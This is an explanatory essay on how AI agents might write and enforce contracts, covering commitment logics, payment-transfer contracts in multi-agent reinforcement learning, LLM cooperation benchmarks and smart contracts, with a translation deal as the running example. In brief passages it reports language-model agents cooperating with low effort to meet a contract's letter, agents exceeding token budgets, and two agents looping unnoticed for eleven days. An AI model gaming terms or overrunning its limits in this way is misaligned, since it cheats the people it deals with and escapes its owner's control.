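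Such overconfidence can keep a dispute going. Suppose B thinks it has a 60% chance of recovering $50 for the five pages, and S thinks it has a 60% chance of paying nothing. B then expects to win $30, and S expects to lose $20. If fighting would cost them more than $10 in total, they still do better to settle. If it would cost less, they may fight, so making disputes very cheap to resolve could lead to more of them.

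Solan and colleagues recommend that judges treat disagreement among other judges as evidence of ambiguity. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, would go further by asking a large representative sample what the disputed words mean and binding the parties to the majority's reading. Such a survey would correct a judge who mistakes a minority view for the obvious one. But it would cost far more than $50, and a bare majority is weak evidence of what two particular parties understood.

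### If drafting costs almost nothing

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could very cheaply find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep them. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets, including the costs of these tasks, help explain how firms are organised. If these costs fall, contracts should become more detailed. In the example above, a clause that saves $30 becomes worth writing once its cost falls from $50 to 50 cents.

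They may still not become complete. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, model a contract that divides a continuous range of performance into bands and treats everything within a band alike. Let *t* be the width of a band. When bands are already narrow, splitting one brings a gain roughly proportional to *t*³, because the new terms fit only slightly better. The drafting cost is roughly proportional to *t*², because the contract must distinguish each level of performance in the upper half from each level in the lower half. With constants *g* for the gain and *k* for the cost, a split is worthwhile only if

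*g t*³ > *k t*², or *t* > *k*/*g*.

If AI cuts *k* to a hundredth of its value, the narrowest band worth splitting also shrinks to a hundredth of its width. That width is still above zero, so the best contract has a finite number of bands unless drafting is free.

In the model, if drafting is free, the best contract is complete even when proof is expensive, because the parties pay to prove only what actually happens. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, infers that cheap AI drafting should push contracts towards completeness, then gives reasons to doubt it.

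Two of these doubts come from the model's own assumptions. One is that the parties know the full range of possible performance in advance. The other is that they can buy evidence to tell any two levels of performance apart at a finite price. The model therefore doesn't cover events that nobody imagined or facts that nobody can prove.

An AI model can help with foresight by listing hundreds of things that might go wrong with a translation job, including a full folder. Someone must then decide what S and B want in each case, and Shahidi and colleagues concede that no owner can specify every edge case for an agent. B's owner may not know what a late page is worth during a printers' strike until one happens. In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (2008) treats the effort of thinking through contingencies as separate from the effort of writing them down. Each side may also spend effort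 looking for contingencies that favour it, which moves money between them without improving the deal.

When one party drafts a contract, the other must check it. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, argues that the effort of reading a contract matters as much as the effort of writing it. A contract of 300 clauses contains 44,850 pairs of clauses, and any pair might hide a trick like the rough drafts on Friday night. S's agent may be able to check every pair, but S's owner has to trust that it did. Easier drafting also makes a difference only if agents use it, and language-model agents tend to omit contingency clauses when they write their own contracts.

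Rinehart also suspects that a court would throw out a contract drafted by two AI agents, because American states forbid non-lawyers to draft legal documents for others. A statute in 49 states lets electronic agents form contracts without human review, which gives some reason to doubt this prediction, but the statute doesn't settle who may give legal advice.

Rinehart is strongest on proof, and doubts that data logs would meet legal standards. That doubt seems too pessimistic for the 20 late pages, since a time-stamped upload is very strong evidence of when they arrived. It fits the five faulty pages better. The List can show that a product name is wrong, but however many clauses the agents add about quality, B still needs someone to read the pages and judge whether a printer could have run them, and S needs a reason to accept that judgment.

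## How can obligations be written so that a machine can track them?

Someone has to read a page to judge whether it is fit to print, but a program can check most of what S and B promised each other by counting uploads, reading a clock and seeing whether $1,000 has reached an account. To work out what each side owes after these events, the program needs the obligations written in a form where fixed rules determine how each event changes them.

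Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which independent programs interact, worked on this problem long before language models. Their basic unit is the commitment, which Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes as

C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*).

A debtor *x* commits to a creditor *y* to bring about a condition *p*. The commitment arises in a group *G*, such as a marketplace with its own rules, and the group also settles disputes between *x* and *y*.

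Later versions add what has to happen first. In the notation of Chopra, Oren and colleagues (2010), in *Analyzing Contract Robustness through a Model of Commitments*, the debtor commits to bring about one condition, the consequent, if another, the antecedent, holds. Leaving out the group, which stays the same throughout, S's side of week 3 becomes

C(S, B, B pays $1,000 by Monday, S delivers 100 pages by Friday 23:59).

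In Singh's account, a commitment does not depend on what the two agents believe. In one of his examples, a professor who mails a student an assistantship offer is committed from that moment, even though the student has not yet read it. This suits software agents because it is hard to reconstruct what they believed when they made a deal.

### The life of a commitment

S and B create the commitment when they sign. S owes nothing until B pays. B's payment *detaches* the commitment, which means that S's obligation becomes unconditional. S then *discharges* the commitment by delivering 100 pages in time.

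Creating and discharging are two of the six operations that Singh lists. The other four allow for a change of plan:

- *Cancel*: S withdraws, if the group's rules allow it.
- *Release*: B or the group lets S off.
- *Delegate*: another translator takes over S's obligation.
- *Assign*: B passes its claim to someone else, such as a publisher that has bought the manual.

S can cancel the commitment by sending the right message, but announcing that the pages are done doesn't discharge it. Singh considers the rules for cancelling as important as the conditions for success. For example, a rule might let S drop this job only if B has dropped a related one.

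Singh's 1999 notation leaves out time for simplicity, so it can't distinguish a late delivery from one that is still to come. *Cupid*, a later language for commitments, adds deadlines. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) uses Cupid and distinguishes two kinds of failure. A commitment expires if the antecedent doesn't happen in time, and the debtor violates it if the antecedent happens but the consequent doesn't follow in time.

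### Week 3, event by event

Leaving quality aside for now, a program that tracks S's commitment would record the following:

| Time | Event | State of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | S and B agree | Created |
| Monday | B pays $1,000 | Unconditional |
| Friday, before 23:59 | 80 pages arrive | Unconditional |
| Friday, 23:59 | The deadline passes | Violated |
| Saturday | 20 more pages arrive | Violated |

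Under Cupid's rules, a late event fails in the same way as one that never happens, and the program dates both failures to the deadline. The pages that came on Saturday therefore don't change the result. The 80 pages that came on time don't change it either, because S would have violated the commitment in the same way by sending none.

S and B could get a more useful answer by writing 100 commitments of one page each. S would then discharge 80 of them and violate 20. They would also need a rule for what follows a late page. The lawyer's version of the contract charged S $2 for each page that it delivers after the deadline, which becomes

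C(S, B, page *n* arrives after Friday 23:59, S pays $2).

But the rule charges nothing for a page that never arrives. A judge would notice this and award B damages for missing pages, whereas a program would apply the rule as written, so S would do better to abandon a late page than to finish it. S and B could fix this by setting a charge of $2 for a page that arrives up to a week late and $10 for one that arrives later or not at all.

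They also have to decide whether B may withhold the next $1,000, which the one-line note left open. If B's promise to pay has no antecedent, B must pay for week 4 whatever happened in week 3. If its antecedent is that S met the week 3 deadline in full, B owes nothing. S's commitment for week 4 then never becomes unconditional, so 20 late pages end the whole deal. If the parties want a rule between these two, they have to write it down.

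Strict deadlines can also hurt B. If B pays on Tuesday, S's commitment for that week has already expired, so S has $1,000 and owes no pages. B needs a further commitment from S to return late payments.

### Agents that consult their commitments

Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues built Azorus so that agents could use commitments when deciding what to do. It extends Jason, a programming language for agents that have beliefs, goals and plans. The programmer declares the commitments and the messages that agents may exchange, and Azorus turns these declarations into queries that an agent can make as it runs.

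In the main example, a seller offers goods at a price. If the buyer pays within five seconds of the offer, the seller must ship within five seconds of the payment. If the seller violates this commitment, a second one requires it to refund the buyer within two seconds. Before shipping, the seller's agent checks that the goods are in stock and that the payment came in time. If the goods are out of stock, it sends a refund.

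The agent can also ask about the future. For example, one plan finds the orders whose deadlines will pass within the next ten seconds and ships them. S could run a similar query on Friday afternoon to see which pages are about to become late.

A programmer could try to write such rules directly, without commitments, but it's easy to get them wrong. For example, "ship if the buyer has paid" would make the seller ship even after a late payment, when it no longer has to. The number of cases also grows quickly. The example has only three parties and six kinds of message, but Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues count 658 complete runs, which differ in who sends and receives what, and in which order.

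The paper demonstrates Azorus with code excerpts and does not measure how well agents perform with it. The agents also follow plans that a programmer wrote, so the examples don't show whether a language model would check its commitments or act on what it found.

Commitments also don't guarantee that anything happens. Suppose a seller promises to ship if the buyer pays, and the buyer promises to pay if the seller ships. Both can wait forever without violating either commitment. Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues suggest that one side may go first if it trusts the other or if little money is at stake. S and B avoid the deadlock because B pays first.

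### Checking a contract before signing

If a contract consists of commitments, the parties can check it before they sign. *Checking correctness of business contracts via commitments* (Desai, Narendra and Singh, 2008) defines a contract as *safe* for a party if the party would be no worse off taking part than staying out, and *beneficial* if the party would be better off. To automate part of the check, the paper assigns values to the states that commitments can reach.

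The translation deal benefits both S and B if both perform. But if S can keep the money and deliver nothing, B may end up $1,000 worse off, so the deal isn't safe for B. A commitment to refund B helps only if someone can make S honour it.

A program can also check whether commitments conflict. Chopra, Oren and colleagues propose several rules, including one that a party should never have to break one commitment to keep another. Suppose one clause obliges S to keep B's text on its own servers, and another obliges S to send every page to an outside proofreader. Each clause is reasonable on its own, but S can't keep both. A program can find the conflict if somebody has encoded the fact that sending a page to a proofreader takes it off S's servers.

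Commitments that don't contradict each other can still add up to more than an agent can do. If S can translate 150 pages a week and has already promised 80 to another client, it can't also deliver 100 to B that week. S can check this easily, but B can't unless S reveals its other work, and S may prefer not to.

Chopra, Oren and colleagues also propose rules for finding gaps. Every promise of a service should come with a standard of quality and a further commitment that applies if the debtor breaks the first. If the creditor cares how the debtor does the work but can't see it, the debtor should also have to keep records. S and B's one-line note has a gap under these rules because it includes no commitment that applies when pages are late.

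The researchers tried the rules on a real contract in which a university juggling club agreed to send two jugglers to a dinner for £160. The contract bans the jugglers from drinking before they finish but provides no remedy if they do. It includes a warning that a low ceiling restricts the performance, but no term covering what happens if the jugglers arrive and find the room too low. The rules only identify such gaps, and the club and its client still have to decide who should bear the loss.

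A debtor can break the further commitment too, so the rule seems to require an infinitely long contract. Chopra, Oren and colleagues reply that some of these commitments can come from the surrounding legal system, where the last resort is a lawsuit.

Before these checks can run, someone has to express the contract as commitments. Wyse and colleagues note that formal methods of this kind often need human experts to do this. If the expert, or a language model doing the same job, records a deadline incorrectly, the program will check the wrong terms and may find no problem.

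### Obligations and powers

Contracts often let one side choose what happens next. *Symboleo*, a formal language for legal contracts, therefore separates obligations from powers, as Wijayakoon, Dong and colleagues explain in *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated by Large Language Models* (2025). An obligation is a duty to act when certain conditions hold, and a power is a right to change the other party's legal position. In their example, adapted from the terms of a digital currency, the issuer has the power to blacklist an address, which blocks transfers to and from it.

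S and B could agree that B gains the power to end the deal if any pages are late. In week 3, B might use this power because it has found a better translator, or keep S because 20 late pages did B no harm. An automatic rule would have to state in advance how much lateness should end the deal. With a power, the program only has to check whether pages were late and whether B sent notice. The decision is left to B, so S should expect B to act in its own interest.

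Singh had already described powers in terms of commitments. B has a power over S if the group is committed to changing S's obligations when B asks. On this account, B's power to end the deal depends on the group's readiness to recognise it, which matters if the group is a platform that can change its rules.

### Contracts built from payments

In 2000, Simon Peyton Jones, Jean-Marc Eber and Julian Seward designed a notation for financial contracts that starts from payments instead of duties. A trader builds complicated contracts from a few simple contracts and operations, called combinators. The contract *one*(USD) pays its holder a dollar. *Scale* multiplies a contract by a number, *and* joins two contracts, *or* lets the holder choose between two, and *give* swaps the two sides. Other combinators set dates.

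The number in *scale* can be an observable, meaning a quantity that both sides can look up, such as an interest rate. For S and B, it could be the number of late pages. If B deducts the late fee from its next payment, S's payment on Monday of week 4 is

*scale*(1,000 − 2 × late pages, *one*(USD)),

which comes to $960 after week 3.

Every contract is built from the same few parts, so a rule for valuing each part is enough to value any contract. Two contracts joined by *and* are worth the sum of their values. *Give* turns a gain into an equal loss, and a choice between two contracts, written *or*, is worth the better of the two when the holder chooses. Banks care about this because they need to know a contract's value long before it pays anything.

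The approach works well when only money changes hands. The combinators can reduce a payment because pages were late, but they can't express that S owes B a page. They also have no equivalent of a violation, so the notation doesn't specify what happens if B fails to pay the $960.

### Limiting what an agent may use

An owner may also want a contract with its own agent. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an incident in late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and it cost $47,000. The paper proposes a formal contract that limits how much an agent may consume and how long it may run.

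Their contract has seven parts:

1. the input the agent receives
2. the output it must produce
3. the tools and skills it may use
4. its budgets, for example for tokens (the units of text a model processes), web searches or money
5. a time limit
6. the criteria for success
7. the conditions that end the task

Each criterion for success has a weight, and the agent succeeds if the weights of the criteria it meets add up to at least a set threshold. Suppose S's owner gives a weight of 0.5 to delivering every page, 0.3 to using the right product names and 0.2 to finishing by Friday, with a threshold of 0.8. An agent that delivers every page with the right names on Saturday scores 0.8 and succeeds, so the owner has made punctuality optional, perhaps without meaning to.

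If the agent uses up any of its budgets, its task ends. Ye and Tan want software to enforce this because a request in the prompt may not be enough. They cite earlier work in which language models often exceeded tight token budgets. An agent may hire other agents, but the budgets it gives them can't add up to more than its own.

In Ye and Tan's experiments, the contracts cut token use by 90% in tasks that agents repeat and refine, and usage varied far less from run to run. A cap on tokens should reduce their use, so the more important question for an owner is how much it lowers quality. Ye and Tan report a measurable trade-off between token use and quality.

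Stopping at the first violation makes sense for a runaway agent, but it would be a poor rule for S and B. If S's agent had stopped at Friday's deadline, B would have received 80 pages but never the other 20.

The framework also shows that formal definitions can contradict each other. An agent that uses exactly its budget of 100,000 tokens is within its limit under one definition, but the rule for ending the task counts a budget as violated once usage reaches the limit. The agent therefore both keeps and breaks its contract. Similarly, an agent that runs out of time has violated its contract according to Ye and Tan's description, but their table of transitions classes the contract as expired. These errors are easy to correct once someone notices them, but until then, two programs that follow different definitions will give different answers about the same agent.

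### Who decides whether a page is publishable?

S and B can add a quality requirement to their formal contract by requiring that *publishable*(*n*) be true of every page *n*. The notation then specifies exactly what S owes if the requirement is met and what it owes if it isn't. But somebody still has to decide whether *publishable*(*n*) is true of the five pages with wrong terminology.

Singh distinguishes a commitment to make the sky green from a commitment to make it appear green to the creditor. S and B have a similar choice. They could replace *publishable*(*n*) with "B accepts page *n*", which a program can track because acceptance is a message. B could then reject good pages to claim $10 for each. S and B could instead write "the judge model accepts page *n*", as in the scheme Ciliberto and colleagues describe. This takes the decision away from B, but the model may be wrong about the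 page.

A quality requirement can be hard to check even when it is stated as a number. In one of Ye and Tan's examples, an agent that reviews computer code must correctly identify at least 80% of the issues. Checking this requires knowing how many issues the code contains. An examiner knows that number on a test, but nobody knows it on a real job, where the agent is used because the issues haven't been found yet.

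If B supplied no List of product names, S may also be unsure what "publishable" covers, and think one reading likely and another possible. A commitment cannot represent this uncertainty. Wyse and colleagues mention a 2026 proposal that might make this possible. In it, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner argue that a theory of how people reason about agreements needs a formal account of how they represent contracts in their minds, and suggest probabilistic programs as a candidate. A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, so it can describe several possible meanings and how likely each is. Evidence then changes the probabilities.

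To see how this could work for S, suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that B wants its own product names or just a correct translation. It also assumes that 80% of clients who want their own names supply a list, compared with 10% of other clients. If B supplies no list, the probability that it wants its own names falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

This may be a good description of what S should believe about the deal, but a program that moves money needs an amount. B is claiming $50 for the five pages. S and B would have to agree on whether an 18% chance means that S owes nothing, because the other reading is more likely, or about $9, which is 18% of the claim.

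## How can a contract work by changing the payoffs?

A commitment only records what S owes B, whereas a payment-transfer contract gives S a reason to deliver. It moves payoff between the parties depending on what happens, but leaves them free to act as they like. With a late fee, for example, S can still deliver on Saturday if it is willing to pay the fee.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, give such contracts a precise definition. They work with Markov games, in which the agents' actions in the current state determine everyone's reward and the next state. A contract *θ* is a function that takes the state *s* and the agents' actions *a* and returns a payment for each agent, which can be positive or negative. An agent *i* that would normally receive the reward *rᵢ*(*s*, *a*) now receives

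*rᵢ*(*s*, *a*) + *θᵢ*(*s*, *a*), where *θ*₁ + *θ*₂ + … + *θₙ* = 0.

Because the payments sum to zero, the contract neither creates nor destroys reward. The total can rise only if the agents choose different actions.

One agent proposes the contract, and the payments apply unless another agent vetoes it. Nobody can break this kind of contract, because it forbids nothing. A program that tracks commitments would record that S violated its promise in week 3, whereas a payment-transfer contract would just charge S for 20 late pages.

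### A price on defection

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Christoffersen and colleagues use a version where every payoff is zero or a loss, and add a contract under which a player who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 1.5.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
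| Cooperates | Defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Defects | Defects | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, player 1 does better by defecting no matter what player 2 does. If player 2 cooperates, defecting brings 0 instead of −1, and if player 2 defects, it brings −2 instead of −3. Player 2 faces the same choice, so both defect and get −2 each, although both would prefer the −1 each they would get by cooperating.

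With the contract, player 1 does better by cooperating, whatever player 2 does. It gets −1 instead of −1.5 if player 2 cooperates, and −1.5 instead of −2 if player 2 defects. Game theorists call such an action dominant. Player 1 doesn't need to trust player 2 or predict its choice, which is useful when the players are software agents that have never interacted.

Any transfer above 1, not just 1.5, makes cooperation dominant, because a player would otherwise gain 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. If both players cooperate, neither pays.

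### Setting the late fee

S and B can choose a late fee in the same way. Suppose S could finish 20 pages by Friday only by paying for overtime, which would cost an extra $4 a page. If the late fee is $3 a page, S delivers late, because it saves $80 on overtime and pays only $60 in fees. The $2 fee in the lawyer's version of the contract would also have been too low to make S deliver on time. If the fee is $5 a page, S pays $80 for overtime to avoid $100 in fees.

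Raising the late fee also affects the choice between delivering a page and abandoning it. With S's production cost of $6 a page, a $5 late fee and the earlier $10 charge for a missing page, S's costs for each page would be

- on time: $6 + $4 = $10
- late: $6 + $5 = $11
- never: $10.

S has no reason to prefer delivering on time to delivering nothing, so B has to raise the charge for a missing page above $10, for example to $12.

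A fee that makes S deliver on time isn't always a good idea. If a late page costs B only $1, a $5 fee makes S spend $4 on overtime to spare B a $1 loss, which leaves them $3 worse off together. A $1 fee would compensate B in full and let S deliver on Saturday. If a late page costs B $7, a $7 fee gets the page delivered on time. Setting the fee equal to B's loss therefore makes S choose what is best for the two of them together, even if B doesn't know what overtime costs S. But B has to know its own loss, and S has to believe the figure B gives.

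### Threats that nobody would carry out

A good contract helps only if the agents agree to it. To predict whether they will, Christoffersen and colleagues use the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a standard idea from game theory.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. This definition allows some odd results. Suppose B makes a single offer for the whole job, with enforced payments, and S announces that it will refuse anything below $13 a page. Each page is worth $14 to B, so if B believes S, its best offer is $13, which leaves it $1 a page. S accepts, and neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

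But suppose B offers $7 anyway. S can accept and make $1 a page, or refuse and make nothing. If S cares only about profit, it will accept, so its threat was empty. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats because it requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points the agents never reach if they follow their plans.

### Why every equilibrium is efficient

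Christoffersen and colleagues prove that in any fully observable Markov game, not just the Prisoner's Dilemma, adding a rich enough set of contracts makes every subgame-perfect equilibrium produce the highest possible total reward.

The proof uses a forcing contract, which specifies the plan with the highest total reward and requires any agent that departs from it to pay the others more than it could gain by doing so. Under this contract, each agent does best by following the plan.

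The proposer also has to get the contract accepted, which it can do with a transfer at signing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −2 without a contract and −1 if both cooperate. Player 1 can propose the forcing contract and require player 2 to pay it 0.9 at signing. Player 2 accepts because it gets −1.9, which is better than −2, and player 1 gets −0.1.

In any equilibrium, the agents sign a contract that isn't wasteful. If they refused to sign or signed a wasteful one, the best plan would bring a higher total, so the proposer could offer every other agent slightly more than it would get by refusing and keep the rest. The others would accept and the proposer would be better off, which contradicts equilibrium, where no agent has a better option.

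The same argument shows that the proposer takes the whole gain. Player 1 can raise the signing fee from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. In equilibrium the fee is exactly 1, player 1 gets 0, and player 2 gets −2, the same as without a contract. Player 2 is then indifferent between signing and refusing, but it can't refuse in equilibrium, because player 1 would respond by offering it a slightly better deal.

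If B alone could make an offer in the translation deal, it would propose $6 a page. S would propose $14 in the same position. Either way the deal creates $3,200 over the month, and the proposer gets all of it. People often reject very lopsided offers even when doing so leaves them worse off, but the theorem assumes agents that care only about their own reward. An owner whose agent always receives such offers would gain nothing from the contracts, even if they work perfectly.

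### What the theorem needs

The set of contracts available to the agents must include one strong enough to change what they do. If a platform lets S and B agree only on late fees of up to $3, no contract there will make S pay for overtime. The set must also allow signing transfers, or the proposer may not be able to compensate an agent that would lose from the plan.

Christoffersen and colleagues show with an example that the result can fail if several agents can propose contracts, even when the set of possible contracts is rich. Tewolde and colleagues cite a related result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, who found in 2005 that the Prisoner's Dilemma remains unsolved when each player can commit to payments without the other's consent.

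Payments must also be worth about as much to the agent that receives them as to the one that makes them. This assumption is reasonable for firms that trade in dollars, but Tewolde and colleagues note that it fails when an agent would have to hand over something with sentimental value to its owner.

The contract can also charge only for things that can be detected. A late fee needs only a clock, but a fee for careless work needs someone to detect the carelessness and, if S disputes it, prove it. The journal version of the paper, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), shows that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents can observe only part of what happens. This is weaker than the original result, because higher welfare may still be well below the best possible.

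In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) had language models play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player chose whether to cooperate and whether to put in high or low effort. The models agreed on a contract, which the experimenters enforced, but it could depend only on whether a player cooperated, not on effort. Models told to maximise their own payoff cooperated 82% of the time but reached the best joint outcome only about 40% of the time. Many of them cooperated with low effort, much as S might upload rough drafts on Friday to avoid the late fee.

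Models instructed to maximise the group's total reached the best outcome almost every time, 60 percentage points more often than models without that instruction. When the researchers removed the hidden choice of effort, the gap fell to 16 points and was no longer statistically significant, so that choice seems to explain most of the gap.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no contract can close such a gap between self-interested agents, and conclude that agents need to care about one another's welfare. The proof is less informative than the experiment because it assumes that, under any available contract, the best outcome isn't an equilibrium in some situations, and the loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. The helpful models were helpful because they were instructed to be in their prompt, and B can't easily check S's prompt. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a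 single selfish agent can ruin the result for a group of helpful ones.

The theorem also assumes that every payment is made. In a simulation, the programmer adds the transfer to each agent's reward. In the translation deal, S already holds B's $1,000. Unless B can deduct the late fee from a later payment, someone other than S would have to hold enough of the money to cover the fee.

### Teaching agents to use contracts

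Agents may not find an equilibrium even if one exists. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They used groups of two, four and eight agents in five domains, with five training runs. Some domains were single-move games, and others simulated traffic, pollution or the use of a shared resource over many steps. Selfish agents that could sign contracts earned more in total than selfish agents that couldn't.

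Learning which contracts to sign is hard. Early in training, an agent may try a good contract, do badly because the agents haven't yet learned how to act under it, and learn to refuse such contracts. A larger set of possible contracts contains better ones but takes longer to explore. Haupt and colleagues reduced this problem with a training method adapted from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents to handle several goals at once.

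These agents couldn't read or write, so the researchers had to decide in advance what kinds of contract existed, and the agents learned only which to propose and accept. Language models can invent their own terms, but then someone has to work out what those terms require.

### Bargaining over iron and diamonds

In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to language models playing the video game Minecraft. They adapted Voyager, an existing agent of this kind. Two agents, Gizmo and Glitch, negotiated a contract in ordinary English and then played while a judge applied its terms.

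In one task, the agents mined iron and diamonds, which they valued differently. Without a contract, each took what it could, and some of the ore went to the agent that valued it less. In the published negotiation, the agents quickly agreed that Gizmo would mine all the iron, worth 48 emeralds to Gizmo, and Glitch would mine all the diamonds, worth 30 emeralds to Glitch. They spent the rest of the conversation negotiating how many emeralds Gizmo should pay Glitch.

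| Proposal | Payment to Glitch | Gizmo ends with | Glitch ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmo's opening offer | 10 | 38 | 40 |
| Glitch's reply | 14 | 34 | 44 |
| Gizmo's second offer | 9 | 39 | 39 |
| Glitch's second reply, which Gizmo accepted | 11 | 37 | 41 |

The total is 78 emeralds in every row because the payment only shared out the gain, like the signing transfer in the theorem. The gain itself came from dividing up the ore. But neither agent tried to take everything. Both appealed to fairness, and Gizmo accepted 11 after Glitch argued that diamonds took more effort to mine.

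Glitch rejected the opening offer as unfair because it did not subtract the 10 emeralds from Gizmo's share. It then wrongly claimed that a payment of 14 would leave them equal, and Gizmo caught that error.

The final text requires Gizmo to pay 11 emeralds at the end, but it doesn't specify what happens if Glitch mines some of the iron. A strict payment-transfer contract would attach a payment to each such action. With the prose version, the judge has to decide whether Gizmo still owes all 11, which is the kind of reinterpretation the formal definition was meant to avoid.

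In another task, mushrooms grew back only if the agents kept a river clear of slime. Contracts improved the result here too, and a contract that gave each agent one permanent job did better than one that made them swap jobs regularly, because swapping wasted time. Yocum and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, so the results are better evidence that language models can negotiate useful terms than of how often they do.

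Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Get It Cooperating* that language-model agents could cooperate by using commitment devices, which are arrangements that bind an agent in advance. The benefit was less clear in complex games that changed over time, where the agents had trouble using the devices strategically.

### Contracts against other ways to cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues used the CoopEval benchmark to compare contracts with other remedies. They tested five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and ran Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, for six configurations in total. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

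The models played four dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two sellers undercut each other's prices, one in which an investor has to trust a partner to share the returns, and one in which three players can pay into a common pot. The pot grows by half and the players share it equally, so a player that pays in $1 gets back only 50 cents, although the group gains.

In the contract condition, each agent wrote a proposal, then voted for every proposal it approved of. Before playing, the agents decided whether to accept the winning proposal. Tewolde and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

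| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Contracts | 80% |
| A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 70% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Changing partners, whose recent play is visible | 32% |
| Changing partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 23% |
| None | 7% |

Contracts did better than mediation mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the weakest models, often failed to delegate to a mediator when they should have. When the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, contracts, mediation and repeated play all recovered at least 99% of the gain. The advantage of contracts is therefore largest when an agent may meet a partner that reasons badly, which seems realistic for agents that deal with strangers.

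Some models benefited much more than others, which the averages don't show. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114%, meaning it earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%. In the common-pot game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts and 1.04 without any arrangement, although its results with contracts varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice to its partners.

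An agent that can veto a contract should never end up worse off than it would be with no contract. But the veto helps only if the agent understands what it is signing. B's owner should therefore check how much of the gain B's agent keeps, as well as whether its deals succeed.

### Why both agents might still refuse

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, the players can reach it in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts. Their proof uses a contract under which every player that cooperates collects a large payment from each of the others. If everybody cooperates, these payments cancel out.

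This result is weaker than the theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues, which covers every equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues prove only that a good equilibrium exists, and they point out that there is also another in which everybody rejects the contract and defects.

The difference comes from how the agents reach agreement. Suppose S and B have voted for a good contract and must each accept or reject it without seeing the other's answer. If S expects B to reject, S's answer changes nothing, so S may as well reject too. B can reason the same way. Both then reject a contract that would have helped them, and neither could have done better by changing only its own answer.

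If B alone proposes and S alone responds, S's answer decides whether the contract goes ahead. S can't justify rejecting a profitable offer by saying the contract will fail anyway, because it will fail only if S rejects it. With more than one responder, each could again reject a profitable offer because it expects the contract to fail anyway, unless they answer in turn, so that each knows when its answer is decisive.

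Giving one agent the right to propose therefore rules out the bad equilibrium, but it lets that agent take the whole gain. Voting on several proposals can produce a fairer split, but everyone may refuse the proposals.

That risk seems to have been small for the models in CoopEval. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players accepted the winning contract even more often. The models had more trouble writing a contract that worked. In the common-pot game, 94% of their proposals would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. But in the investment game, most models made cooperation an equilibrium in only 50% to 67% of their proposals, and Claude did best at 83%.

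## What happens when the contract is a program that carries itself out?

A late fee only gives S a reason to deliver if someone can collect it, and S may have spent B's $1,000 by Friday. A smart contract instead puts the money under the control of a program that pays it out when certain conditions hold, whatever S and B want by then.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, developed the idea of smart contracts in the 1990s, before blockchains existed. The online magazine Right Click Save quotes his 1996 definition of a smart contract as "a set of promises, specified in digital form", together with the protocols through which the parties keep them. In *The Idea of Smart Contracts* (1997), Szabo proposed building contract clauses into hardware and software to make breaching them expensive, and suggested the vending machine as the "primitive ancestor" of smart contracts.

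A vending machine controls the snacks, so a buyer can't take them without paying and nobody has to sue. *All smart contracts are ambiguous* (Grimmelmann, 2019) lists the machine's weaknesses. It sells only snacks, and buyers can't read its code, so they have to trust that pressing C4 produces the packet in C4. Someone could also threaten the technician who holds the key, or smash the glass. A blockchain is meant to fix all of this. It can run many kinds of contract, anyone can inspect the code, no single person controls it, and the assets are digital, so there is no physical container to break open.

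Szabo's *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* (1997) is about relationships that an algorithm can specify, not every agreement. An algorithm can count S's pages, but it is much less suited to deciding whether they are good enough to print.

### From deposit to payment

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, each keep in full. No copy is the official one. Bitcoin's ledger mainly records transfers of currency, whereas Ethereum's also stores programs and runs them on a simulated computer. The translation deal would run on Ethereum in five steps:

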